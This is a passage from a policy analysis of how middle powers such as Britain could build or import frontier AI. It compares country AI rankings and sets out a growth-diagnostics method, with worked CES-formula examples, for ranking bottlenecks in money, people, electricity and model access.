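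### What pooling makes easier

Spending $500 billion over four years would come to $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. That is affordable in principle, but it is less than a fifth of the capital spending that five American technology companies expected in 2026, which Brookings puts at more than $700 billion in total.

Leicht still thinks no treasury would agree to pay its share today, because the project has no clear way to earn the money back. He would sell it to governments as a strategic asset, like an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make a profit. Unlike Mistral, the project then wouldn't need to find customers before each new model. But a frontier model needs replacing far sooner than an aircraft carrier, so the spending wouldn't stop after four years.

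Pooling could also help with recruitment, since an engineer who hesitates to join a small national team might join a large shared laboratory with good colleagues and enough chips. The Oxford blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for California decades ago and people from countries that might never join, and citations don't measure the ability to manage a large training run.

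Pooling probably helps most with sites. The 6.5 gigawatts would be more than all the AI capacity Britain hopes to have by 2030, but Canada, Norway and Australia could each host part of it. The Oxford blueprint proposes fewer main sites than members, so that staff can work together. Some governments would therefore have to pay for jobs and data centres in another country, which would be hard to defend at home.

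### What pooling makes harder

A joint project needs decisions that many governments can accept, but an AI laboratory may have to decide within days whether to abandon an expensive training run. Leicht proposes giving each country one representative who understands the technology and keeping everyone else away from the engineers. This might work while the project is going well. If the first model disappointed, parliaments that had contributed tens of billions would want to know why and would probably demand more control.

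Members might also leave. The United States could offer one of them large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. He thinks Japan and South Korea probably can't be relied on to join either. Britain, Japan and South Korea all signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did Australia, which he had counted among the likely founders. Australia's signature suggests that its government still sees its future in AI with the United States, though the declaration doesn't stop it from joining another project.

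Collecting all the members' money on the first day would make leaving expensive. It would also make a clearly failing project hard to stop, since no member could get its contribution back.

American pressure is the most serious difficulty, because the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents (AI systems that write software on their own). Leicht suggests buying several thousand subscriptions to these agents early and replacing them as soon as the project has its own. His leverage for securing chips would be the machines and parts that Nvidia's suppliers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and, according to BCG, South Korea supplies roughly 80 per cent of the fast memory in AI chips. But if South Korea stays out, the coalition cannot use that memory as leverage.

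guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has so far given Europe almost no influence over American export controls and has mostly attracted more pressure, because Washington can retaliate in trade, finance and defence. Leicht hopes that American officials will expect the project to fail and leave it alone until it has its chips. That may be right, but it is a questionable basis for spending $500 billion.

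A US-led project would avoid most of this pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes one in which allies and companies would share the cost of very large clusters. Middle powers would get a share in a frontier project with far less risk of losing their chips. But they would presumably still depend on Washington, and that dependence is the main reason for the other plans.

### The case for importing

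In February 2026, four months before his plan for a joint project, Leicht argued that middle powers should import frontier AI rather than try to build it. He agreed that they need the best models, because their companies compete with foreign ones and attackers will soon have nearly the best models too. But he thought they were already too far behind in money, power, chips and people, and that even their most ambitious plans would only match what America had a year earlier.

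He was especially worried about projects that fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will be tempted to delay, year after year, admitting that it needs foreign models. He also did not think that staying slightly behind the frontier would be cheap. A developer that follows independently has to spend nearly as much as the leaders but earns less, and one that copies the leaders needs access to their models.

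He instead proposed long-term agreements with several foreign developers, designed to address different risks. A country should be able to switch suppliers if prices rise, and should buy computing from several places to guard against shortages. Secure domestic data centres and a fallback such as Mistral would limit the damage from a complete cutoff.

Leicht has since made one part of this more concrete. A country would help a developer build about a gigawatt of data centres within one or two years, and in return the country's companies would get access to the same models as American companies. If Washington then tried to restrict access, the developer would have a reason to lobby against the restriction, because it would not want to lose the data centres.

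Few countries could offer this today. The UAE might manage a gigawatt in that time, but Loughton could not get even 50 megawatts. The agreement would also cover only models on general sale. Leicht accepts that access to restricted models such as Mythos would depend mostly on security standards and a country's ties to China. He prefers agreements with companies to ones with the US government, partly because Britain's technology deal with Washington stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks.

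Critics think importing would make the dependence permanent. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) attacks a later essay in which Leicht proposes combining European industry's data and expertise with American frontier models. She expects this to let American companies capture still more of Europe's economy. Her concern is reasonable, since a carmaker that has rebuilt its factories around one supplier's model can't easily switch. But if open-weight models are much worse, a European factory that refuses the best model is also worse off.

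### What changed in June 2026

Leicht published *The Moonshot* the weekend after Washington's order cut off Fable 5. He had never disputed that a country should build its own frontier model if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be trusted to share them, but he had doubted that both conditions were true. He thought the suspension made the second more likely, because American officials had cut off allies without seriously considering the effect on them. He concluded that sceptics, including himself, had dismissed a joint project too readily.

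The suspension also shortened his timetable. On 19 June, while Fable was still unavailable, he told 80,000 Hours that he had expected at least another year to arrange access agreements. But he said the suspension was not evidence against such agreements, because American customers had lost Fable too.

He still thought that no middle power could build a frontier model alone, that the joint project probably wouldn't happen, and that agreements with American companies were the better option. He would support the project if governments were truly willing to pay for it and if Washington blocked the agreements, for example by stopping chips from reaching allied data centres. Fable came back soon afterwards, but American developers later withheld new models from British testers.

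The reply by guywj suggests a cheaper first step. Middle powers would form the coalition now but use it only to bargain for access, by combining the Dutch machines, Korean memory, Canadian energy and other things that American AI companies need. This would test whether the members could stay together before they spent $500 billion, and a coalition that lasted would be the beginnings of a joint project. The drawback is that delay raises the price. Leicht estimates that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, so if the coalition bargained for a year and failed, the project could cost $700 billion or more.

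## What existing country rankings measure

A government choosing between a national model, a joint project and contracts with foreign developers would want to know what its country most lacks. Most published comparisons of countries' strength in AI show how much of each input a country has relative to others, but whether an input is a bottleneck depends on how much a little more of it would help.

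### How BCG calculates its scores

BCG's *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 June 2026, compares the United States, China and selected middle powers on 19 indicators in six groups. Six indicators concern intellectual property, four concern capital, three concern talent, and data, energy and compute have two each.

For most indicators, BCG divides a country's value by the highest value in the comparison, so the leader gets 1 and a country with half as much gets 0.5. It usually averages the scores within each group of indicators, but it doesn't combine the groups into a total. BCG doesn't adjust for population because it regards competition in supplying AI as largely a matter of scale. That makes sense when comparing countries that want to build a frontier model, since a given training run needs as many chips in Denmark as in the United States.

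But these scores measure a country's distance from the leader, which can differ greatly from its distance from what a project needs. The United States spends so much that almost any other country will look short of money. The largest Chinese technology companies made $63 billion of capital investments in 2025 and the largest American ones more than $400 billion, so China would score at most 0.16 on that indicator. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

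Dividing by the highest value also works badly for scales without a natural zero. BCG uses an index from Epoch AI to measure the ability of a country's models. The index originally set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the leading country's models averaged 150 and another country's averaged 130, the second country would score 0.87, which looks close to the leader's 1 even though GPT-5 came out more than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

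Averaging can also hide a problem. BCG's compute score averages data-centre capacity and access to advanced chips, for which a country gets 1, 0.75 or 0.5 depending on export controls. Britain's 2 gigawatts of data centres are about 4 per cent of the American total, but if Britain gets full marks for access to chips, its compute score is 0.52. In the energy group, the price of electricity counts as much as the wait to connect a 50-megawatt data centre. Loughton initially needed 50 megawatts, and the wait was a larger problem there than the price. Even so, the waiting time is probably BCG's most useful indicator for finding a bottleneck, because it measures a delay that a project would face.

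### What BCG's indicators miss

BCG doesn't measure training data directly. It roughly estimates how much data people produce by multiplying a score for the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by a score for the affordability of mobile data. BCG acknowledges that this ignores the rules on using the data. Switzerland, with about 9 million people to China's 1.4 billion, would score around 0.01, but the Apertus team there had more web text than it could use. It lacked user feedback and good practice problems, which more mobile subscriptions would not have provided.

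Practical know-how is also largely missing. Four of the six indicators for intellectual property count patents or highly cited papers, or rate patent quality. Motif's engineers learned to rescue a failing training run, but that skill adds nothing to a patent count. The other two, a country's share of notable models and the capability of its best ones, come closer to measuring know-how, but they measure results, which also depend on chips and money.

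No indicator covers access to foreign models, although BCG discusses the suspension of Fable 5 in the same article. BCG could have scored this access the way it scores access to chips, but an annual average would have barely changed, because most countries' scores would have fallen from 1 to 0 on 12 June and largely recovered by 1 July.

Safety infrastructure has no indicator either, so Britain gets no credit for its AI Security Institute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists governance and security among the parts of national AI capacity that policy discussions often neglect.

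### What a count of projects can show

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts government-supported AI projects rather than the AI resources a country already has. To qualify, a project needs documented government support, an explicit aim of strengthening domestic AI capacity, and a real investment in infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or data project. A project that a government has only announced can qualify if it has a documented commitment behind it.

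CNAS calculates the shares for infrastructure (59 per cent), models (32 per cent) and data (9 per cent) by number of projects, so a $3.5 billion AI cloud in Abu Dhabi counts the same as a $4.2 million computing project at the University of Cape Town. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, but CNAS cautions that this total mixes planned spending with money that governments have already spent.

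The count measures what governments chose to fund, which may not be what limits them. A ministry can buy a computing cluster with one contract and display it publicly, but it can't hire a team of experienced engineers that way. Some of the governments that funded the many infrastructure projects may already have more chips than their engineers can use.

CNAS's rules also exclude many possible remedies, so a government could spend its whole AI budget on its actual bottleneck and hardly appear in the index. The rules leave out most research grants, pure regulation and contracts that mainly buy access to commercial models, and they have no category for power stations, visas or institutes that test models. Canada's C$1.7 billion for attracting researchers and Britain's spending on AISI would therefore probably not qualify.

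### Control over the supply chain

The CNAS index is more informative about dependence on foreign companies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so at least half of the projects rely on American suppliers.

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) summarises a review by the organisation Augur that examined dependence more directly. The review covers energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals in 12 countries and blocs. Augur assesses autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, and resilience, meaning the ability to sustain them through a shock. It considers the United States and China fully sovereign, and South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partially sovereign. It ranks the EU and the United Kingdom below these five,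 and considers Israel, Singapore and Australia largely dependent.

Resilience is close to what countries needed during the suspension of Fable 5. But a country can control part of the supply chain without being able to take part in frontier development. The Netherlands ranks above the EU, presumably because of ASML's chip-printing machines. These machines give the Dutch government some bargaining power, but they don't give a Dutch team the skills to train a model. Singapore is in the lowest group, yet its companies can buy most of the best models. Augur's six segments also leave out skilled people, money and safety infrastructure.

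### Whether the lowest score is the bottleneck

The World Innovation, Technology & Services Alliance (WITSA), a group of technology industry associations, publishes an index meant to find each economy's weaknesses. According to WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), the index uses 83 indicators to score 105 economies on infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, uses of AI, data, policy and investment. For 27 of these economies, WITSA had enough data for only 44 core indicators. It publishes a combined score for each economy but no overall ranking. *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026) explains that each economy also gets a target for improving three areas.

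WITSA usually measures indicators relative to population, the size of the economy or employment, which can give very different results from BCG's totals. BCG names talent as one of the main American strengths, while WITSA finds that the United States falls short of its benchmark for talent. Both can be right. In Zeki's data, for example, Canada has far fewer AI researchers than the United States but more per person. The total matters more for building a frontier model, since a small country with a high share of talented people may still have too few of them. WITSA publishes an alternative version that accounts for absolute size.

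Entrepreneurship, meaning the formation and funding of AI companies, is among the three weakest areas for 89 of the 105 economies. If weaknesses were spread evenly across the seven areas, that number would be 45. But the difference partly reflects how WITSA set the scale. WITSA (2026) gives a world average of 30.6 out of 100 for entrepreneurship and 62.8 for data. If WITSA had set the top mark for entrepreneurship half as high, the average would have been around 60, and many economies would have had a different set of weakest areas without having changed.

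WITSA replies, in effect, that entrepreneurship matters because it is one of the two areas most closely associated with an economy's overall score. That doesn't show more startups would improve the other areas, because founders also go where there are already investors, customers and skilled staff. WITSA also sells reports and advice to governments that want to act on their results, though it says this has no influence on the scores. Still, Motif's success suggests that new companies can matter a lot, even in a country with several large technology firms.

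WITSA also concludes that a country needs strength in all seven areas to get a high overall score. This is partly a result of how the score is calculated, since it combines the seven. To test whether one weak area holds back the others, a researcher would need a separate measure of success, such as the quality of the models a country trains.

### Costing a model for Brazil and Mexico

Costing a specific model avoids many of these problems. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, asked what Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024. They assumed 3 × 10²⁴ operations and compared two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older A100, over 90 and 150 days. The number of chips is

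N = C / (T × p × u)

where C is the total number of operations, T the training time in seconds, p the chip's maximum speed and u the share of that speed the engineers achieve. The study sets u at 55.2 per cent. The last column below instead uses the share that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1, about 11 per cent of the maximum for 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 and 21 per cent of the maximum for 16-bit arithmetic on the A100.

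| Scenario | Chips, by the study's formula | Cost in the study | Cost at SK Telecom's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $14 million | $73 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8 million | $44 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $33 million | $84 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $20 million | $51 million |

The study's figures have some errors. For example, its text gives 350 H100s for 150 days, but the formula gives 350 for 90 days. The costs for Brazil also seem to leave out the 16 per cent import duty that the study assumes. Including it would raise the cost of the most expensive scenario to about $38 million.

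Malagon and colleagues found that all four scenarios stayed within three limits: 50,000 chips per country, 10 megawatts of power and a budget of $52 million. Export controls were not a bottleneck because even the largest cluster needed less than 5 per cent of the permitted chips. The 50,000-chip limit came from the American rule of January 2025, which is no longer in force, but a country that needs about 2,000 chips could stay within a much stricter limit.

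The budget result is less certain. It assumes that each H100 performs about 1,100 trillion useful operations per second, roughly five times what SK Telecom got from similar chips. At SK Telecom's efficiency, both 90-day scenarios would exceed the budget. The 150-day scenarios would still fit, which supports the study's advice to train for longer when money is short. The study includes only the costs of hardware and electricity, not those of engineers, data, failed runs or safety tests, so it can't show whether any of those would be the bottleneck.

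Because the study's target is modest, a country aiming for the frontier can't conclude from it that export controls don't matter. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is 33 times the study's target. Even with the study's optimistic efficiency, a 90-day run of that size would need about 11,700 H100s, 10.6 megawatts of power, which is slightly over the limit, and $460 million, which is nearly nine times the budget. At SK Telecom's efficiency, it would need about 61,000 chips, so the old export limit would also have been a constraint.

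Brazil and Mexico can download DeepSeek-V3 for free. Training a similar model would mainly give them experience, control over the training data and better results in their own languages. These benefits may be worth $14 million, or even $73 million, but their models would be well behind the frontier.

### South Korea's place in different comparisons

South Korea ranks high in most comparisons, but its exact position varies considerably. The table includes results reported by Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026), Chatham House, The Korea Times' *Korea climbs 8 spots to rank 10th in global digital, AI competitiveness* (2026) and Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*.

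| Comparison | South Korea's position | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 data | 4th of 36 | Activity in research, business, policy and other areas |
| Global AI Index, 2024 | 6th of 83 | AI investment, innovation and implementation |
| IMD business school, 2026 | 10th of 70 | Digital and AI competitiveness |
| Augur, April 2026 | Second of four groups | Control over the supply chain |
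| BCG's comparison, June 2026 | A country with "narrower strengths" | Total capacity to supply AI |
| BCG's readiness index, October 2026 | Top group | Ability to benefit from AI |

Rankings in Stanford's index depend heavily on how the indicators are weighted. South Korea scores 17.24 out of 100, and Canada, in tenth place, scores 15.56, according to Aigazine. The United States scores 78.60. Stanford HAI sets the default weights by its own team's judgement and lets users change them, and slightly different weights could move South Korea down several places. South Korea ranked seventh in the previous edition, but Stanford has since cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, AI Spectrum India reports, so part of the rise may come from the new method. The data end in 2024, before the national model contest began.

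The rankings also differ because they use different indicators. IMD ranks South Korea first for government digital systems, which help with public services but not with training a model. Augur includes chips, so South Korea's strength in memory counts in its favour. BCG's June article mentions that strength too, but none of its 19 indicators measures chipmaking.

A country's rank also depends on whether an indicator is adjusted for the size of its economy. IMD ranks South Korea first for research and development spending as a share of the economy. BCG instead uses the total research spending of the world's 20 largest technology companies, which strongly favours the United States.

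BCG's two results differ because they measure different things. The October index covers more than 75 economies and measures whether a country can take advantage of AI. It puts South Korea in the same group as the United States and China, which can reasonably encourage a Korean minister who wants hospitals and factories to use AI. The June comparison is more relevant to a minister deciding whether to fund a frontier model, because the model will need the same chips, power and engineers however well Korean companies use AI.

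## How to rank the bottlenecks of one country, with a worked example

A minister who has decided to fund a frontier model still has to choose whether to spend the next billion on engineers, power lines or something else. Country rankings can't settle this, and the AI field has no standard method that can. In January 2026, *AI Ready* (2026), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, was still only an analysis "towards" a common framework for measuring countries' readiness for AI.

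Economists who advise poor countries have long faced a similar problem, and a government can borrow their methods. The procedure below pairs their method for identifying constraints with a standard formula for combining inputs, then adjusts for cost and time. This pairing is not an established standard for AI, and its results are only as reliable as the guesses that go into it.

### A procedure in seven steps

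1. Choose a level of participation, such as building a frontier model or adapting and using other people's.
2. Suppose that the country already has the chips it needs for this.
3. Check the permissions that someone either grants or refuses, such as an export licence.
4. Look for signs that an input is holding the country back.
5. Estimate how much more the country could do if it had more of that input.
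6. Divide this gain by what it would cost and how long it would take.
7. Repeat the exercise under other assumptions and see whether the order changes.

The choice of level comes first because the rest of the ranking depends on it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for middle powers: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. A country that hedges mainly needs suppliers and people who can switch between them, and may never need a large training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can train models at the leaders' pace, but think control over deployment, data and governance is within reach. If they are right, ranking the bottlenecks to building models is useful to many countries mainly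 as a warning about how much building would cost.

A government also shouldn't take its list of candidate bottlenecks from its own AI strategy. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and checks which of them 117 policy documents mention. About a third of the elements are never mentioned, while about a third of all references concern just four elements: public investment, standards bodies, rules on hosting data, and national datasets.

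Their report also separates what a country's companies supply from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are located in Vietnam. Location matters most for hosting, but who employs the engineers and owns the model matters more for building. Liu and Turobov caution that neither location nor a company's headquarters gives a government control.

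### Why the largest shortage may not matter most

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) provides the method for spotting constraints. It was written for governments that had received long lists of recommended reforms but had the political strength for only a few. No government can carry out every reform at once, though that would work in theory, and carrying out whichever ones happen to be feasible may achieve nothing or even cause harm.

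They also reject starting with the worst problem. For example, removing a country's very high tax on foreign borrowing would barely help if companies had nothing profitable to invest in.

In Hausmann and colleagues' model, easing a constraint has a direct benefit, λ, and side effects on every other constraint. The side effects can be harmful. For example, lowering a tariff on steel makes a protected car industry more profitable, which draws more money into an industry that may already be too large. Nobody can predict most of these side effects, so they recommend choosing the constraint with the largest λ, where side effects are least likely to outweigh the direct benefit.

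### Four signs that an input is limiting

The hard part is recognising a large λ. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) offers advice on this in the form of a "mindbook", which suggests how to think instead of giving step-by-step instructions. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) summarises the approach as four signs.

The first is a high price, meaning what one more unit of the input would be worth to someone who needs it. Meta's reported offers of more than $100 million to individual researchers are an example. But the market price can fail to reflect a shortage. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2016), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, ask how far inadequate supply shows up in high average prices. At Loughton it would hardly show up, because the developer can't buy the missing power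 at any price. On the earlier estimate that a year's delay costs a one-gigawatt site $6 billion, the loss is about $6 million per megawatt. Even the highest fee that Ofgem proposes for accepting a connection, roughly $950,000 per megawatt, equals the loss from only about two months' delay, so a developer with a real project should be happy to pay it.

If an input is a bottleneck, changing it should also change the results. SK Telecom's engineers more than tripled their training speed by changing the settings on the same chips, which suggests that know-how had been limiting them. By contrast, removing websites that had refused AI crawlers from the training data made no measurable difference to the general test scores of models like Apertus.

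People also try to get around a constraint that seriously limits them. Developers in Lanarkshire plan to generate their own electricity, and others train their models abroad. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models through mass queries, which suggests that access to those models is worth considerable effort.

Finally, companies and projects that need little of the input should do better than those that need a lot. Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips, raised more than £500 million in November 2026 at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. A chip designer doesn't need hundreds of megawatts, while the Loughton data centre, which needed a large grid connection, lost its only customer. This fits with electricity limiting Britain, although investors may simply like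 chip companies.

None of these signs is proof, but each can shift the odds. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that electricity is its bottleneck. If long queues for connections appear in 90 per cent of countries where electricity is the bottleneck and 30 per cent of the others, finding a long queue raises the chance to 67 per cent:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

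According to Lippolis, the economist Avinash Dixit suggested that researchers collect such frequencies in a table. No such table exists for AI, so the 90 and the 30 are guesses.

Mercer-Blackman's *Constraints to growth* raises a more serious objection, that the method seldom gives development banks priorities in practice because almost every problem looks like a major constraint in some context. Another is that the price test fails when a country lacks both supply and demand. Canada has no frontier developer, so no Canadian company is bidding for people who can run a frontier training job. Their pay in Canada could therefore look ordinary even if the country had hardly any of them.

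### A formula for estimating the gain

To get from a list of suspects to an order, a government needs at least a rough estimate of what more of each input would achieve. Economists often combine inputs with the formula

Q = (Σ aᵢ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is how much of an input the country has, divided by the leader's amount, and aᵢ is the input's weight. The weights add up to 1, so the leader has a Q of 1. The number ρ describes how well inputs can replace one another. At ρ = 1 they replace one another perfectly and Q is a simple weighted average. As ρ falls below zero, a shortage of one input becomes harder to make up with the others, and when ρ is extremely negative, only the lowest score counts.

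In this illustration, a country scores 0.5 for people, 0.25 for electricity and 0.1 for money, with equal weights and ρ = −1. Raising each score to the power −1 means dividing one by it, which gives 2, 4 and 10. Their average is 16/3, and Q is one divided by that, or 0.1875. Doubling the money score changes the 10 to a 5 and raises Q to about 0.273, a gain of 45 per cent. Doubling the electricity score instead raises Q by 14 per cent, and doubling the people score raises it by 7 per cent.

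A simple average of the same scores reverses the order. The table shows the gain from doubling each input at several values of ρ.

| ρ | People | Electricity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely negative | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| −5 | 0% | 0.2% | 89% |
| −1 | 7% | 14% | 45% |
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.61 | 46% | 29% | 16% |
| 1 (simple average) | 59% | 29% | 12% |

With equal weights, the country should double its scarcest input if ρ is negative and its most abundant input if ρ is positive. Averaging the scores in an index amounts to assuming ρ = 1.

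Part of the reversal comes from doubling, which adds much more to a high score than to a low one. If the country instead adds 0.1 to one score, a simple average rises by 12 per cent whichever score it is. At ρ = −1, adding 0.1 to the money score raises the result by 45 per cent, while adding it to the people score raises it by only 2 per cent.

Nobody knows the right ρ for a country's AI inputs. The closest evidence comes from companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI developers can replace research compute with researchers. When they measured compute by its total amount, their result was equivalent to a ρ of about 0.61, meaning the two replaced each other fairly well. When they instead measured it by the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, the two hardly replaced each other at all, implying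 an extremely negative ρ. Data from the same companies therefore led to opposite results, depending on whether experiments were assumed to need frontier-scale compute.

Other work assumes that inputs are hard to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, which means a negative ρ. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores companies' readiness for AI, uses a value equivalent to −5, although it writes ρ with the opposite sign. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to expect human labour to be a complement, at least for now. If AI agents can do only some parts of research, people become the bottleneck for the rest.

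A negative ρ seems right for building a model, because engineers can't train anything on chips without power, and more power doesn't fix a failing training run. The case for a negative ρ is weaker for adapting models, because a company that lacks specialists can often pay a supplier to do the work.

The formula also needs a clear definition of Q. *AI Sovereignty* assumes that a nation's AI power depends on its total computing capability. Defining Q that way would capture an electricity shortage, which leaves chips switched off, but not the weakness of a team that runs all its chips and still trains a poor model. For building models, the quality of the finished model would be a better measure.

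The bottleneck also changes as inputs grow. In the example with ρ = −1, money is still the best input to double after it has been doubled once. After the second doubling, money scores 0.4, and doubling electricity would add 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for money. A government that plans only for today's bottleneck may therefore apply for a grid connection four years too late.

### Dividing by cost and time

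The best input to increase first depends on cost and time as well as gain. Suppose in the same example doubling money costs $10 billion and takes a year, doubling people costs $1 billion and takes a year, and doubling electricity costs $1 billion and takes four years. Dividing each gain by its cost in billions and its time in years gives 6.7 for people, 4.5 for money and 3.6 for electricity. Money is still the bottleneck because doubling it brings the largest gain, but by this measure the government gets more for its first billion by recruiting.

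Dividing by time is crude, since it treats a gain that arrives in four years as worth a quarter of one that arrives in a year. In AI even a quarter may be too much, because each score is relative to the leader and falls whenever the leader moves ahead. If the leader doubles its spending in a year and the country in the example spends the same as before, the country's score for money drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and Q falls by 38 per cent.

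### Britain as a builder

Suppose a British company wants to build a frontier model and already has the chips for the kind of cluster that the Oxford blueprint prices at $10.8 billion in 2027. If clusters cost $30 billion to $53 billion per gigawatt, this one would need very roughly 200 to 360 megawatts. Britain would not forbid the project. The company would need foreign permission mainly to use the American models that help engineers write code.

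Having the chips removes the largest cost but leaves many others. Leicht divides the $500 billion for his joint project roughly as follows: up to $300 billion for chips and data centres, $25 billion for rented computing, $65 billion for staff, $25 billion for buying parts of existing companies, $13 billion for energy, $3 billion for foreign AI agents, and $80 billion for maintaining public support, for instance with cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres. Without the computing, staff are the largest technical cost. The energy budget includes $3 billion for running costs, which looks far too low because it works out at less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour at full power. Even with the $23 billion estimated earlier, staff would still cost more than energy.

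British public funding is much smaller. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million per company. £10 million would pay fewer than three experienced engineers for a year at $5 million each. The autumn 2026 Budget added £60 million to the fund for AI in industry and machinery. That money is part of an AI package of more than £700 million, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists in about a dozen parts. The package doesn't include a plan for a frontier model, but much of it is for security, so it would be unfair to judge it as such a plan.

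A shortage of skilled people is harder to assess. BCG ranks Britain third for notable models and influential AI papers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* separates three problems that governments tend to call a skills shortage: the country has too few skilled people, companies can't get access to the ones it has, or hiring them is too costly or risky. Britain's problem looks more like the second. London has engineers who know how to train a frontier model, but they work for Google. A credible employer with money would do more to solve this than another thousand doctoral students.

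A rough calculation shows how much the location of training matters. It uses equal weights, ρ = −1, and scores of 0.3 for people and 0.05 for money, both set by judgement. Mistral had raised 2 per cent as much capital as OpenAI, and this company scores a little higher for money because it already has its chips. Electricity scores 0.2 if the company must train in Britain and 0.5 if it can train in a country such as Norway.

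| Gain from doubling | Training in Britain | Training abroad allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 55% | 65% |
| Electricity | 10% | 4% |
| People | 6% | 7% |

Money ranks first in both columns. In the first column, its score would have to rise above 0.2, four times the assumed figure, for electricity to overtake it. The order of people and electricity is much less certain because it changes with the site. The gain from a new British power line depends on how good the alternative is, and training has a fairly good one.

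Timing is another reason to rank money and people highly. Parliament can approve a budget within a year, but a large new grid connection may not arrive until the 2030s. Recruitment is also urgent, according to Leicht. People who move between laboratories take unpublished methods with them, but each recruit will know less as leading developers divide their staff into more separate groups. He adds that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, which would slow a British team until it had good coding agents of its own.

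### Britain as a user

A country that adapts and uses foreign models needs very little of what a country building its own needs. British firms currently have permission to buy the models on general sale, so the question is how much Britain would lose if that permission were withdrawn.

Suppose that a quarter of staff use a frontier model and produce 10 per cent more with it, so that total output is 2.5 per cent higher than without it. The June suspension lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, or about 5 per cent of a year. If something similar happened every year, and open-weight models preserved four fifths of the benefit in the meantime, the annual loss would be

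2.5% × 0.2 × 19/365 ≈ 0.03%

A long cutoff is less likely but would do more damage. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access for the whole year, and the fallback preserves half the benefit on average, the expected annual loss is about 0.06 per cent. Doubling the number of staff who use the model well would add another 2.5 per cent. Even if the new users gained only a tenth as much as the existing ones, doubling their number would be worth about four times as much as preventing the long cutoff.

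All these inputs are invented, and one suspension is almost no evidence of how often others will happen. But for ordinary companies the difference is large enough that skilled people should come first and access second. For those who defend hospitals or power stations against hackers, access probably comes first, because an average loss of output doesn't capture what happens if attackers have a better model than the defenders for 19 days.

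The government seems to want both independence and access to foreign models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the plan's investments as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. Yet techUK reports that the plan's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The deal makes sense for a laboratory that needs the best models now, but another export order could abruptly suspend it.

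The table provisionally ranks the bottlenecks for both levels, with 1 as the tightest limit. "Measured" describes the evidence, and all the ranks are judgements.

| Input | Evidence on Britain | Status | Building | Adapting and using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £500 million public fund, with small investments | Measured | 1 | 6 |
| Skilled people | Many researchers, but no count of engineers with frontier experience | Unknown | 2 | 1 |
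| Practical know-how | Present in London, mostly inside Google | Judged | 3 | 7 |
| Electricity | Waits into the 2030s at some sites | Measured | 4, or 2 if training must happen in Britain | 4 |
| Access to the strongest models | Lost for 19 days in June; future risk uncertain | Past measured, future judged | 5 | 2 |
| Training data | Plenty of English text, probably little user feedback | Judged | 6 | 3 |
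| Safety infrastructure | Strong public testers; no known site for holding frontier weights | Testing measured, storage unknown | 7 | 5 |

Know-how ranks just below people because experienced recruits would bring it with them. Data ranks higher for adapting a model than for building one because hospital or court records can greatly improve a specialised model.

### The United Arab Emirates as a host

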